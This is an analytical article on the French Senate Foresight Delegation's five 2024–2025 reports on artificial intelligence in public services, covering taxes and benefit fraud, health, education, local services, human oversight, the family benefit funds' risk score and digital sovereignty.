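# "AI and the Future of Public Services": the French Senate Foresight Delegation's Reports of 2024 and 2025

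## How the five reports were planned, written and published

Between April 2024 and February 2025, the Foresight Delegation of the French Senate (Sénat) published five reports on how artificial intelligence (AI) could change public services. The series is titled *L'IA et l'avenir du service public* ("AI and the future of public services"). Each report covers one field: taxes, benefits and fraud; health; education; local services; or the environment. These are information reports, so they do not bind ministers or administrations. They are of interest for what senators learned by asking public bodies which AI tools they actually had, and for the conditions the senators then set for expanding the use of AI.

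### The delegation

The Foresight Delegation (*délégation sénatoriale à la prospective*) studies long-term change and does not draft or vote on laws. It was new in January 2010, when the Senate invited guests to the delegation's first workshop and presented foresight as the Senate's third task, alongside making laws and scrutinising the government (Sénat, 2010). According to the workshop record, the opening speaker credited Gérard Larcher, then the Senate's president, with the idea.

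The delegation has 36 members. The political groups fill the seats in proportion to their size, while seeking balance between the Senate's standing committees. The delegation can adopt reports, make proposals and request a plenary debate. Senator Christine Lavarde chaired it throughout the AI series, wrote the foreword and co-wrote the environment volume with two others.

### From a first hearing to five volumes

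The delegation began its public work on 13 December 2023, when it heard Gilles Babinet, co-chair of the Conseil national du numérique, an advisory council on digital affairs. On 8 February 2024, during a trip to the World AI Cannes Festival, it met Yann Le Cun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Patrick Martin, head of the employers' federation Medef; and Guillaume Avrin, who coordinated France's national AI strategy.

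The programme became public on the evening of 26 March 2024, when the delegation and OPECST, the office through which deputies and senators assess science and technology, jointly questioned the two heads of the government's AI Commission. In the minutes, OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), Lavarde announces a report on taxes, benefits and fraud for the following week, and later ones on health, education, the environment and local areas. All five were published. The dates and numbers below come from the Sénat's lists of the delegation's reports. A rapporteur is a senator who holds the hearings on a subject and writes the report on it.

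| Volume | Subject | Senate number | Date | Rapporteurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taxes, benefits and fraud | 491 (2023–2024) | 2 April 2024 | Didier Rambaud, Sylvie Vermeillet |
| 2 | Health | 611 (2023–2024) | 21 May 2024 | Christian Redon-Sarrazy, Anne Ventalon |
| 3 | Education | 101 (2024–2025) | 30 October 2024 | Christian Bruyen, Bernard Fialaire |
| 4 | Local services | 342 (2024–2025) | 13 February 2025 | Amel Gacquerre, Jean-Jacques Michau |
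| 5 | Environment | 379 (2024–2025) | 20 February 2025 | Jean-Baptiste Blanc, Nadège Havet, Christine Lavarde |

The health volume came out seven weeks after the tax volume, and the education volume more than five months after that. The cause of the longer gap is unclear. The dissolution of the National Assembly in June 2024 is a possible cause, since it disrupted the parallel inquiry into AI at OPECST. The deputy Huguette Tiegna, one of that inquiry's four rapporteurs, did not return to the Assembly in July and so could neither present nor sign its report. But senators kept their seats, and both rapporteurs on education were senators.

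Two other reports are easy to confuse with the series. *Femmes et IA* (no. 607, 16 May 2024), on women and AI, has Lavarde among its four rapporteurs and came out five days before the health volume, but it has no number in the series. A month after the local services volume, Gruny and Senée (2025) covered much the same ground in *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'univers des collectivités territoriales*, written for the Senate's local government delegation. Both had attended the March 2024 hearing, so the overlap can't have surprised them.

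Lavarde called the environment volume the last of the series. When it came up for adoption, Michau asked whether someone should draw the volumes together. Lavarde replied that the delegation planned a synthesis of the points common to all of them and a demonstration of French AI tools, open to every senator if possible. The delegation ended a later cycle of work, on the values of the future, with such a synthesis in July 2026, in *Quelles valeurs en 2050 ?* (Lavarde, Barros and colleagues, 2026).

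### Why one public service at a time

Lavarde gives her reasons in the foreword. She argues that a public service is not a business like any other, and that AI can serve the general interest there only if staff, users and citizens trust it. She says trust starts with knowledge. People still project many fantasies onto the technology, and examining it sector by sector, with concrete cases, is a way to show what it can and cannot do. She also demands that AI in public services work for people and under their control, fit French law and administrative organisation, and not leave the state dependent on any supplier.

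The claim that knowledge leads to trust is the weaker part of this argument. When presenting the local services volume in *IA, territoires et proximité*, Gacquerre and Michau (2025) mentioned a survey by the Observatoire Data Publica, which tracks the use of data in local government, that showed distrust of AI rising. Gacquerre thought everyday familiarity was nonetheless reducing that distrust. That may be so, but knowing more about a tool can also give people better reasons to be wary of it, and a good volume should sometimes have that effect.

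*IA, impôts, prestations sociales et lutte contre la fraude* (Rambaud and Vermeillet, 2024) gives a more practical reason for separate reports. AI affects different kinds of work so differently that a general report on "AI in the state" would have to stay vague. Tax offices and benefit funds do almost nothing but process information, while teachers have to be in front of pupils and nurses at the bedside, and no software removes that part of their jobs. The delegation also had to respect a division of labour with OPECST. At the joint hearing, OPECST's president, the senator Stéphane Piednoir, claimed technological choices for his office, such as open or closed models and public or private computing power, and the delegation took the uses of AI.

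Lavarde also cited the AI Commission in support. The Prime Minister had set it up in September 2023 under Philippe Aghion, an economist of innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure. Its fifteen experts heard more than 600 people and consulted some 7,000 more through an app. Their report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, reached the French President in mid-March 2024. It made 25 recommendations and put their cost at five billion euros of public money a year for five years, compared with the roughly three billion over eight years that the state had committed so far. Lavarde quoted a passage that calls on France to mobilise public administrations further around AI and to organise this service by service ("décliner par service public"). She said the delegation had settled on the same approach.

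The Commission can hardly have inspired the choice, since its report was two weeks old and the delegation was a week away from adopting its own first volume. But OPECST's minutes show that the Commission had left the delegation much to cover. Bouverot picked out seven of the 25 recommendations as especially important: training, a fund for companies, computing power, personal data, culture, public research and diplomacy. Apart from the working conditions of public researchers, none of the seven dealt with how the state might use AI in its own services.

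The senators were fairly open about some of the method's drawbacks. Rambaud told the delegation that he was somewhat frustrated with the tax volume because the schedule had been so tight. He called it a "premier jet" (first draft) and said that AI had still been a hazy notion to him six months earlier.

In her foreword, Lavarde promises services that adapt to each pupil, patient, jobseeker and litigant. The series has volumes on education and health, but none on employment services, the courts or the police. Rambaud and Vermeillet describe AI in tax and benefits as generally less sensitive than facial recognition in policing or prediction in justice. The delegation therefore made its case for AI in public services largely without covering the uses that its own rapporteurs considered most sensitive.

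Dividing the subject by sector also meant that no report was devoted to the problems the sectors share. In February 2025, Senator Pierre Barros remarked that the same questions about data and the machines that process it kept recurring across the reports. AI's own consumption of energy and water is one such problem. In *IA et environnement*, Blanc, Havet and Lavarde (2025) treat it as common to all five reports and cover it in a detailed box at the start, but say that examining it in depth is not their purpose.

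### How a volume is made

Two rapporteurs, or three for the environment report, hold hearings and write the text. They present it to the other members, who ask questions and then vote on whether to adopt and publish it. The minutes of that meeting and the list of people heard are at the back of the volume. The votes on taxes, local services and the environment were all unanimous. Unanimity is easy to reach because adoption commits nobody to anything, and the minutes often contain sharper judgments than the vote suggests. Stéphane Sautarel told the rapporteurs on local services that their report raised more questions than it answered. Gacquerre agreed, and Sautarel voted for the report along with everyone else.

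The choice of people heard limits what each volume can establish. For the tax volume, the rapporteurs' own hearings brought in fourteen people, all from the five administrations under study: seven from the tax administration (DGFiP), two from customs and five from the benefit, pension and contribution funds. They heard no union, no association of claimants and nobody from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, although they write in their introduction that none of this will happen without the CNIL, Parliament and citizens. The volume is therefore a good guide to what officials had built and hoped to build, but it has much less evidence about how people experience these services.

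Gacquerre and Michau consulted a wider range of sources, with fourteen organisations that included associations of local authorities, data protection officers and two large suppliers, Orange and La Poste. The delegation's public hearings for that volume also included the science-fiction novelist Catherine Dufour. The environment volume deliberately relied mainly on public agencies and research institutes because the series was about the future of public services.

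Lavarde called the format a "short report", a term borrowed from the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, and gave its length as 50 pages. Including minutes and lists, the tax volume has 88 pages and the environment volume has 100. The Sénat also offers a separate summary of each volume, *L'Essentiel*.

The delegation put particular effort into launching the tax volume. The Senate's communications department made a video in which Vermeillet talks about the "night of death", the finance committee's name for the rush to process thousands of budget amendments. Journalists were asking Lavarde for copies on the morning of the vote. The chapter headings are full of puns, such as *POC en stock*, which combines the abbreviation for "proof of concept" with the French title of a Tintin album. ChatGPT produced the illustrations. Vermeillet told her colleagues that she and Rambaud had also asked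 ChatGPT to produce the report, using only material they supplied, and that the result was rather impressive. The minutes don't show how much of that text, if any, went into the printed version.

### What the senators mean by AI

Gacquerre welcomed the tax volume partly because it would spare later rapporteurs from explaining the basics again. It first distinguishes *machine learning* from conventional software, which follows rules that a programmer has written in advance ("if this and this, then that") and which Rambaud compared to a recipe. Machine-learning software derives its rules from example data. Given the records of companies that have evaded VAT, it can learn what they have in common and look for the same features in others.

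*Deep learning* is machine learning that uses many-layered networks of artificial neurons. Each neuron is a mathematical function, and training adjusts its parameters. Users can see the network's inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps in between. Rambaud saw a legal problem in this because citizens have a right to understand and contest decisions about them.

*Generative AI* produces text, code, images or sound from instructions in ordinary language. The senators' standard example is ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a deep-learning system that has learned from enormous quantities of text which words are likely to go together. Because it relies on probabilities, it can give different answers to the same question, and sometimes false ones.

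The list of definitions does not include *fine-tuning*, though the term appears near the end of the tax volume. It means training an existing model further on data from a particular field. Fine-tuning matters to a government mostly for financial reasons, because the state does not need to build a large model from scratch, though it still needs enough computing power to adapt one to tax law or social benefits.

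Rambaud and Vermeillet reserved the word "AI" for software that learns. This strict definition helped them separate AI projects from older ones that they suspected administrations of relabelling because the word was in fashion. They were less careful with their rule of thumb that machine learning and deep learning suit structured data such as figures, while generative AI suits text. The two deep-learning projects they praise both analyse images. One searches aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools, and the other searches scans of parcels for drugs.

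The delegation reprinted the foreword and the definitions word for word in the volumes on local services and the environment. The account of machine learning was still sound ten months later, but the survey of the market was out of date. In February 2025 both volumes still described GPT-4, at 22 euros a month, as the most powerful model on sale, although the Sénat's summary of OPECST's AI report of November 2024 had already described a newer one, GPT-4o. The delegation also left unchanged Lavarde's opening complaint that public-sector experiments with AI "to this day" remained limited. About sixty pages later in the local services volume, the minutes record the rapporteurs telling the delegation that administrative procedures with AI assistance are becoming widespread.

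## Health, education and local services: can AI bring services closer to people?

Lavarde promises services adapted to each user, and writes in her foreword that generative AI could also bring public services closer to citizens and make them "finalement plus humaine" (in the end, more human). This hope is easier to understand as a response to what happened when the French state moved its procedures online.

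Gacquerre and Michau write that over two decades people became able to look up information and complete procedures without visiting a counter, but lost local branches, direct contact with staff and the chance to have a decision explained. According to Rambaud and Vermeillet, the tax administration (DGFiP) lost 30,000 posts in fifteen years, a quarter of its staff, and cut the number of its local offices while it introduced online and then pre-filled tax returns. They think the service often improved and that nobody would now go back to paper. But they complain that administrations put procedures online without transforming the service behind them, and they describe a feeling of abandonment among users and staff.

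Most of the remedies Rambaud and Vermeillet suggest involve language. An assistant could translate a letter into a claimant's mother tongue, explain a complicated rule simply, draft a reply, transcribe speech for a disabled person or guide someone through an appeal. They think this matters most for social benefits, because claimants are often more vulnerable than other users. They present these uses as possibilities, not as results that a benefit fund has measured.

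### From reading the file to abolishing the form

In April 2024, the assistants that tax offices and benefit funds were building could explain general rules but could not see anyone's file. Rambaud and Vermeillet think this neglects the state's advantage, since a private company can also build a chatbot that explains public rules, but only the state can connect one to people's records. They propose three successive stages. Suppose, for example, that a woman loses her job and may now qualify for housing benefit.

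Today a chatbot can tell a woman who has lost her job the general conditions for a claim, but she has to work out whether she meets them. An assistant with secure access to her records would already have her date of birth and income, and could explain what losing her job changes in her case. At first, the assistant would only read her file. She would still submit the claim herself, but she would not have to give one administration information that another already has, as the state's slogan "Dites-le-nous une fois" (tell us once) promised.

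Next, AI completes the procedure for her. She asks in ordinary language, or the job loss triggers the claim automatically, and the assistant fills in and sends the form. Conventional software would still calculate whether she qualifies. Rambaud and Vermeillet rule out using language models for this because eligibility has only one right answer, while these models work with probabilities.

In the final stage, she no longer fills in a form. The employment service knows that she has lost her job and the tax administration knows her income, so the benefit fund could work out the new amount and pay it without a claim. A language model has little to do at this stage. The hard work is sharing data between administrations and rewriting the rules, and Rambaud and Vermeillet say that the state cannot have a digital revolution without changing the law. Income tax has already moved partly in this direction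 through pre-filled returns and deduction at source, neither of which needed generative AI.

So the change that would help her most depends least on the technology. It would also remove her chance to notice that the fund has the wrong rent on file, so someone would still have to show her the data and let her correct them. In April 2024, all three stages were only expected, and the administrations had no plans to go beyond general information.

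### Health

Distance is a problem in health care. *IA et santé* (Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon, 2024) cites an earlier Senate report which found that 30.2% of the population lived in a "medical desert", an area with too few doctors, up from 18% a decade earlier. Staff are also short of time. The OECD estimates that nurses spend a quarter of their working time entering data. When Ventalon presented *IA et santé*, she said AI could save nurses a quarter of their time, which would be true only if software took over all the data entry. The report concludes that health is well suited to AI because it produces so much data. It finds many experiments, but outside medical imaging AI is not yet part of routine care.

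The evidence for AI is strongest in medical imaging. France invites women aged 50 to 74 to a breast examination every two years, and if the first radiologist finds nothing on the mammogram, a second one rereads it. In a Swedish study, MASAI, using AI for the first reading increased the number of cancers found without increasing false alarms, and greatly reduced radiologists' workload. Another Swedish study and a Hungarian one also found more cancers when AI served as an additional reader. A British study found that the algorithm and human readers performed about equally well. These studies measured accuracy and workload, and all were done outside France. Slightly fewer than half of the women invited take part in the French programme, and reading the images better does not help those who don't attend.

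Emergency patients at the university hospital in Rennes waited 30% less after the hospital installed software that reads X-rays for suspected fractures. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon took this figure from a regional television report, and it does not show how much of the reduction in waiting times was due to the software.

AI is also helping a few hospitals organise care. The hospital in Valenciennes forecasts demand in its emergency department five days ahead and adjusts staffing to match. Four institutions in the Basque Country and the Landes use AI to manage shared imaging equipment. The rapporteurs give no figures for how these tools affect patients.

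The benefits of AI for medical deserts are only expected so far. France has about 5,000 telemedicine booths, mostly in pharmacies. A video consultation saves the patient a journey but still takes up a doctor's time, and the doctor can't do a normal physical examination. AI might shorten the consultation by interpreting the booth's measurements as they come in or by guiding the interview. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon don't think this solves the problem. They want medical practices spread more evenly across the country, and note that telemedicine requires a good digital connection.

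The delegation is also wary of care that becomes too personal. Software that predicts each patient's illnesses may find problems that would never have caused symptoms, leading to needless treatment and worry. It could also let insurers price each person's risk separately, whereas French health insurance depends on sharing risks.

Much of the volume is about access to health data, which French teams need to train their own tools. Redon-Sarrazy warned that hospitals otherwise depend on systems trained on American patients, who may differ from European ones. A French research project waits 18 months on average for its data, while he said the wait in the United States is sometimes only a few days. In France, an ethics committee has one month to give its opinion and the CNIL has two months to decide. Each can extend its deadline once, so permission should take six months at most. Delivery of data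 from the national health database then takes another ten to twelve months. These figures support the rapporteurs' view that much of the delay is technical and contractual, and that France can shorten it without weakening data protection. They recommend common data formats, standard contracts and wider use of the simplified procedures that already cover 72% of requests.

The delegation proposes four lines of action on health: faster access to data, training for health workers, an ethical framework and lasting funding. Grants pay for trials, but hospitals must then cover the running costs, and many suppliers charge by use. The delegation therefore suggests a dedicated hospital budget for buying and maintaining software.

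Before the vote, Michau asked whether AI would reduce inequalities or create a multi-tier health service. Redon-Sarrazy replied that he had met doctors who were far ahead but seemed to be working alone, and that nobody was steering hospital AI projects nationally. He feared inequality between strong and weak hospitals more than between regions. Sautarel said he had heard about similar isolated initiatives for the tax volume. The delegation then adopted the report unanimously. France has since introduced a national strategy on AI in health, which addresses the lack of steering, at least on paper.

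### Education

Bruyen and Fialaire (2024), in *IA et éducation*, found a gap between pupils' and teachers' use of generative AI. In a survey in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, more than 90% of pupils in the first year of *lycée* (aged about 15) had already used it for homework. The rapporteurs had no full count for schoolteachers, but in a survey of higher education, 65% of teaching staff did not use it. The education ministry considers ChatGPT unusable in a school setting, so teachers may try it only privately. Some teachers find it contradictory that the ministry encourages them to adopt AI but keeps the best-known tools out of the classroom.

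Adaptive teaching is the use that comes closest to Lavarde's promise. The software uses a pupil's answers to choose the next exercise and its difficulty. The aim is to keep the pupil in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, where a task is too hard to do alone but manageable with help. The teacher follows everyone's progress on a dashboard and can regroup the class or step in. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI supplier Mistral AI, told senators that a teacher could treat a class of 25 like a class of 12, though this was a hope and not a research finding.

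France has funded a scheme called P2IA, in which companies, researchers and teachers jointly developed five AI tools for French and mathematics in the early primary years. The first round has cost 17.76 million euros, and the ministry expects to spend about 68 million on four rounds. It estimated the potential audience at 53,000 teachers and 1.3 million pupils. In spring and summer 2024, schools used 25,428 licences for the most popular tool, Lalilo, and between 2,978 and 6,431 for each of the other four. If each licence represents one teacher, Lalilo reached almost half of the potential teachers, and the other tools reached between 6% and 12% each.

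These figures measure use, so they don't show whether the popular tool helps pupils learn more than the unpopular ones. Bruyen and Fialaire found that suppliers mostly carry out the impact studies themselves and that studies often look only at marks. The scheme takes a tool from prototype to classroom in 18 to 24 months, which is too little time for a thorough scientific evaluation. Bruyen and Fialaire call for randomised controlled trials, which would compare pupils who use a tool with similar pupils who don't.

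There is even less evidence that AI helps teachers. Generative AI can draft lesson plans, quizzes and marking grids, and the rapporteurs hope teachers will spend the time they save on the pupils who struggle most. Some teachers expect to lose time instead, because they would have to learn the tools and check the output for errors. The Aix-Marseille education authority is piloting AnSu, an assistant that uses a smaller model and is designed for lower secondary classes. Robots that help autistic children communicate are still expensive and used only in therapy or at home, and the rapporteurs want stronger proof of their value.

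Their recommendations follow three lines:

- **A framework for use.** Teachers should get clear guidelines, a choice of approved tools and the chance to test them in real conditions.
- **Mass training.** Initial and continuing training should cover AI for teachers, school heads and inspectors. Pupils should study its social and ethical side as well as the technology, and Pix, the compulsory certificate of digital skills, should include it.
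- **Evaluation and research.** Independent evaluators should assess the tools, and a public observatory should follow groups of pupils over several years.

When Bruyen presented the volume, he worried that if software summarises the book and suggests how to begin the essay, pupils may practise those skills less. The teachers' unions were more sceptical. Unsa's education unions called adaptive learning utopian at this stage, or even dystopian, and Snalc stressed that nobody had shown AI tools to work better than traditional methods.

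The education ministry has since issued a framework for using AI, which directly addresses the first recommendation. Training has moved more slowly. In a 2026 report, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an advisory body, still found low levels of AI training among teachers. This gap is serious because Bruyen and Fialaire had already seen cases where teachers lacked the time or support to take up tools the ministry supplied.

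### Local services

The case for using AI to bring services closer to people is easiest to understand at counters and town halls. At a France services counter, people can deal with many administrations in one place, but no adviser can know all the rules. Rambaud and Vermeillet consider this an excellent use for an AI assistant that finds the answer while the visitor is still there. The state planned to offer one, Albert, to volunteer advisers from mid-2024, but there were no results yet when they wrote.

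Gacquerre and Michau expect AI to give local authorities better knowledge of an area and its residents, faster decisions that take more factors into account, and closer monitoring of how those decisions are carried out. These benefits would give authorities more data about residents but would not necessarily bring them closer to the residents themselves. The rapporteurs warn that AI could make services more impersonal, leave less room for flexible interpretation and shift decisions from elected officials to technicians.

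Some useful improvements don't depend on machine learning. For example, the national council for geolocated information publishes a standard for describing how accessible streets are, so that an application can calculate a route for someone with reduced mobility. This depends above all on the local authority having collected the data properly.

AI may widen the gap between places. According to Gacquerre and Michau, its future in local services depends on money and staff, on access to computing resources, and on whether residents and elected officials accept it. A large city will usually find the money, staff and computing resources more easily than a village. The rapporteurs describe three scenarios, from open distrust through cautious trial and error to orderly deployment, and make about ten proposals meant to benefit every part of the country, including the overseas territories. Residents'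 access to technology also varies. In 2022, 77% of people in France had a smartphone, compared with 94% of those aged 15 to 29, so a service available only by phone app would shut out almost a quarter of the public.

Sautarel's remark about the volume's unanswered questions was fair. Gruny and Senée's report of March 2025 came too early to show whether AI had brought services closer to people anywhere.

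### If the assistant replaces the counter

An assistant that can answer questions and file claims gives an administration a reason to close the counter where someone used to do both. Citizens have already seen this happen when forms moved online. The worry about closures is hard to dismiss because Rambaud and Vermeillet also want the state to say openly that it aims to save money.

The rapporteurs argue that AI should support staff. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon prefer an "augmented" carer to a robot doctor, partly because talking with a patient brings out information that software would miss. Bruyen and Fialaire want teachers to remain central because learning is a social act. These reasons would still apply if the technology improved.

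Rambaud and Vermeillet's reply is weaker. They accept that Albert should work through a member of staff, but only "à ce stade" (at this stage), because the technology still makes mistakes and the state has not mastered it well enough. They even list the fact that people cannot consult Albert from home as a limitation. Once an assistant becomes reliable, their argument for keeping a member of staff between it and the public largely disappears.

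Lavarde went further during the debate on health. After using a telemedicine booth in a pharmacy, she felt that a robot might have examined her better than the doctor on the screen. Ventalon conceded that a robot could handle simple cases. But Lavarde was comparing the robot with a doctor who could not touch the patient. Software can much more easily match a service that has already lost most of its human contact, which is a reason to be careful about which service to use as the standard.

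Redon-Sarrazy asked what would happen to the time that AI frees up. The health volume lists lower spending, more time with patients, more clinical research and a lighter workload for staff as possibilities, but doesn't choose among them. None of the four lines of action for health or the three for education reserves the time saved for patients or pupils.

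## Human oversight, digital sovereignty and skills: the conditions the reports set

The main safeguard in the series is what the senators call human primacy (*primauté humaine*), the rule that AI may suggest a decision but a person must make it. Rambaud and Vermeillet arrived at this rule as a compromise. They think deep learning's opacity and generative AI's varying answers are acceptable when an office only wants a summary of a text. When the answer has legal effects for someone, however, these traits conflict with three constitutional principles. The first is equality before the law, which is undermined if two taxpayers in the same position get different answers. The second is that the law must be accessible, intelligible and clear. The third is the right to an effective appeal, which is hard to use against a decision that nobody can explain.

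### Using systems that nobody can fully explain

Rambaud and Vermeillet still oppose rejecting every system whose decisions cannot be explained. They argue that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, since a judge's ruling, a doctor's certificate and a tax inspector's view of someone's circumstances all contain a personal element that nobody can check. They suggest that AI decisions may one day become easier to explain, whereas nobody will ever be able to prove that a human decision was biased.

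This comparison leaves out that a judge has to give written reasons, which a higher court can test whatever the judge privately felt. The claim that nobody can demonstrate human bias is also too strong, since researchers do it by sending employers pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

They also argue that an answer must always be useful but not necessarily explainable. If AI diagnoses breast cancer better than a doctor, they write, it matters little that the algorithm is a black box. In the health volume, by contrast, Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon say that medical AI must not be an incomprehensible "boîte noire" (black box) and call explainability an ethical imperative.

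The two positions are closer than they sound, because Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon don't ask for a complete explanation, which they consider out of reach for generative AI. They want doctors to understand enough to know a tool's likely biases and discard doubtful results, and patients to understand enough to make informed choices. For example, a system trained on more images of men than of women may do well on average but diagnose women less reliably, and a doctor who knows this can recheck its diagnoses of women. I find no good answer to this argument in the tax volume.

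In the education volume, Bruyen and Fialaire also ask for transparency and for algorithms that outsiders can verify, and they oppose profiling pupils. But the teachers they describe fear unexplained decisions less than losing their job and ending up as a "simple technicien informatique" (mere computer technician) once software does the marking. The volume's clearest example of contested decisions is Parcoursup, the national higher education admissions platform, which uses algorithms to help rank applicants when a course has too few places. Bruyen and Fialaire say that such systems need more explanation and transparency than others.

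### The family benefit funds' risk score

The hardest test of human primacy is at the family benefit funds (CAF), which pay benefits to some 13.8 million households. Since 2011 they have used a statistical model to help choose whom to inspect. It gives each file a score between 0 and 1, based on about 40 of the 300 pieces of information in it, such as family situation, work and income. Statisticians chose factors that correlated with irregularities in past checks. The model uses only the funds' own data, and the CNIL authorised it. About 700 sworn inspectors make the home visits.

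Rambaud and Vermeillet stress that this is simple statistics, not AI. Yet a model whose criteria come from past cases is close to their own definition of machine learning.

In 2021 the score selected 70% of home checks. The visits it selected were only 1% of all the funds' checks, because staff carry out most checks on documents alone. Half of these visits led the fund to reclaim an overpayment, and 27% led it to pay claimants money it owed them. At least 23% led to neither result, since some visits may have led to both.

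Rambaud and Vermeillet contrast the 50% with a rate of 1% for checks in general. This comparison makes the score look better than it is, because a home visit can reveal things that a check of the file cannot. A fairer test would compare these visits with visits to claimants picked at random. The 27% is better evidence for their case, because it supports their point that the technology that finds overpayments can also find people missing out on benefits.

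La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and ATD Quart Monde, an anti-poverty movement, were among those who said the score discriminated against the most vulnerable. The senators reply that family benefits go to vulnerable people by definition, so the charge is hard to accept unless one thinks it fairer to check at random. That explains why claimants are poorer than the general public, but not why some claimants should face more visits than others. If lone parents' circumstances change more often, for example, their files may well contain more errors, and even a perfectly accurate score would send inspectors to honest lone parents more often than to honest couples. Better statistics can't settle whether that is acceptable, because it is a political question.

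The senators concede that someone has to decide which criteria go into the model. Their remedy is unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in data without labelled examples of fraud. They consider this in a sense more objective because nobody gives the software criteria in advance.

This is the weakest claim in their treatment of the score. People would still choose which data the software uses, how unusual a file must be to be flagged and what happens next. Such software finds unusual files, and an unusual household isn't necessarily dishonest. The change would also make the score harder to challenge. *Le Monde* could publish an investigation into the score in 2023 because the national fund, Cnaf, had released the code, variables and weights of two earlier versions. Critics could therefore dispute each criterion. They would have much less to dispute if the software found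 its own patterns, and the senators' own three constitutional principles would be harder to satisfy.

The funds already comply with the principle of human primacy, since inspectors make the visits and no decision about anyone's benefits rests on automated processing alone. The principle does not settle this dispute, however, because the critics object to how the funds choose whom to visit, and that choice depends heavily on the score.

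### When staff approve what the machine proposes

Even where a person takes the final decision, they may simply agree with the software. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon's report treats this risk more seriously than the tax volume does. Guillaume Assié, a professor of medicine, told them that a diagnostic aid that works well can quickly turn into automatic diagnosis. Doctors who see that a system is rarely wrong will tend to trust it every time. They may then miss unusual cases and new diseases, and lose skills they no longer practise. Responsibility could also shift to the supplier, since it would be hard to blame a radiologist for missing a tumour that the software was supposed to find. The rapporteurs call it dangerous to leave carers with a decision that is only formally theirs.

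Rambaud and Vermeillet point to the rule that no tax audit or reassessment may start from automated processing alone, and to the search for undeclared swimming pools, where an official checks every anomaly the software finds. But they give no figures for how often staff reject what a system proposes, and without them one can't tell whether the review is real or a formality. Their demand that productivity gains become budget savings is also in tension with careful review, which takes time that an office will have less of once it has given up the posts.

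The EU's AI Act could make part of human primacy legally enforceable. It classifies AI systems by risk, and its requirements include human control. High-risk systems include those that organise access to health care, decide admission to schools and universities, or evaluate students. Rambaud and Vermeillet expected few difficulties for tax and benefits, and thought only the ban on "social scoring" needed watching. They rejected any reading of the ban that would cover every score attached to a personal file, saying it would outlaw even the points on a driving licence.

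The high-risk duties will take effect later than the senators expected. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, people depend more on data protection law and French rules, under which Parliament must expressly authorise data matching to detect fraud.

These conditions also depend on the CNIL, and both volumes call for it to have more resources. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon add that fines of 35 million euros or 7% of turnover will deter suppliers of high-risk systems only if the regulator can investigate. But they overstate the fines these suppliers face, since fines of that size are for breaches of the rules on banned systems, as the tax volume correctly notes.

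### How much sovereignty, and for which data

On digital sovereignty, the state's control over the models, data and computers it depends on, Rambaud and Vermeillet want the rules to depend on how sensitive the data is. For sensitive data, they rule out closed models, whose parameters the administration does not control. They also rule out training models on internal data in a cloud the administration does not control. For anonymised data, translation or summaries, they would accept consumer products, including ChatGPT. The swimming-pool project already works this way. Google's cloud processes publicly available aerial photographs, while the tax administration compares the results with tax records on its own machines.

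The reports' criticism of Albert follows from this distinction. Dinum, the state's interministerial digital directorate, presented the chatbot as "souverain, libre et ouvert" (sovereign, free and open). It first built Albert on Meta's open model Llama 2, then switched to Mistral 7B, Mistral AI's smallest model, and ran it on state servers. To compensate for the model's limited abilities, Dinum fine-tuned it on 43,000 question-and-answer sheets and 40,000 questions written for the purpose.

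Rambaud and Vermeillet thought this was a lot of work for a poor result. The sheets were public, and ChatGPT already answered most general questions about French public services satisfactorily. Sovereignty "à tout prix" (at any price) could therefore be counterproductive.

The senators are right that public information needs little protection. But people's questions to an adviser at a France services counter soon include private details about income, illness or a separation. The senators also want an assistant that can read people's files, and that too would need the controlled infrastructure they found excessive for Albert.

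Albert was due at the counters in mid-2024. Two years later, three state inspectorates (finance, social affairs and administration) reviewed AI across the public sector in *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026). The report's summary does not mention Albert. The report describes a general "Assistant IA" that Dinum was still testing, with at most 10,000 testers. Several ministries had meanwhile built their own general assistants.

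The French state wanted a sovereign host for health data but had no suitable supplier. In 2019 the Health Data Hub, the national platform that gives researchers access to health data, chose Microsoft's cloud, then the only certified host. The servers are in France, but American law can reach American companies abroad, and many feared that US authorities could access French patients' records. In early 2024 the CNIL approved Microsoft for three years as host of a second data warehouse, for the European Medicines Agency, again because no sovereign offer was technically good enough. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon defended the goal of a secure sovereign cloud, which they did not expect before the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the state was keeping health data on a foreign cloud, although the tax volume says data of this kind should never be stored there.

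The education ministry's ban on ChatGPT in class does not stop pupils from using it at home. Bruyen and Fialaire describe OpenLLM France, a publicly funded project to build an open model for education from documented data, with wider use planned for autumn 2025. Until such tools can compete with ChatGPT, the ban protects data inside the school but does little to reduce dependence on an American company.

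Using a French supplier doesn't by itself ensure digital sovereignty. When Mistral AI released its most powerful model in February 2024, it kept the model closed and offered it through Microsoft's cloud.

Private companies also compete with public services. Rambaud and Vermeillet warn that if public services cannot absorb innovation as well as businesses do, people may question why the state runs them. Companies already sell software that handles customs declarations and chatbots that help taxpayers exploit tax breaks. Few offer help with benefits, and the senators think this is probably because claimants are less profitable customers. If the state leaves these services to the market, the people with the most tax to save are likely to get help first.

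### Few specialists and many unofficial users

In 2024 the tax administration had ten data scientists in its data mining unit, which cross-checks large sets of records to find anomalies, and customs had six. Rambaud and Vermeillet thought both numbers were clearly too low. The whole state had just over 2,000 "data experts", a third of whom worked in its statistical services, and it had far fewer AI specialists.

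Civil service rules and pay make it hard to recruit specialists. The pay gap matters less at the start of a career, when interesting work partly makes up for it, but it widens as specialists gain experience and private employers compete for them. Keeping them is therefore as difficult as hiring them. Small teams can still achieve a lot. Two people did most of the work on LLaMandement, a tool that summarises budget amendments, in under six months, but a service that relies on so few people is at risk when one leaves.

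The state forbade its programmers to use standard tools such as GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Rambaud and Vermeillet called this unthinkable, arguing that it put off job candidates and pushed existing staff to use the tools without permission, a practice known as "shadow AI".

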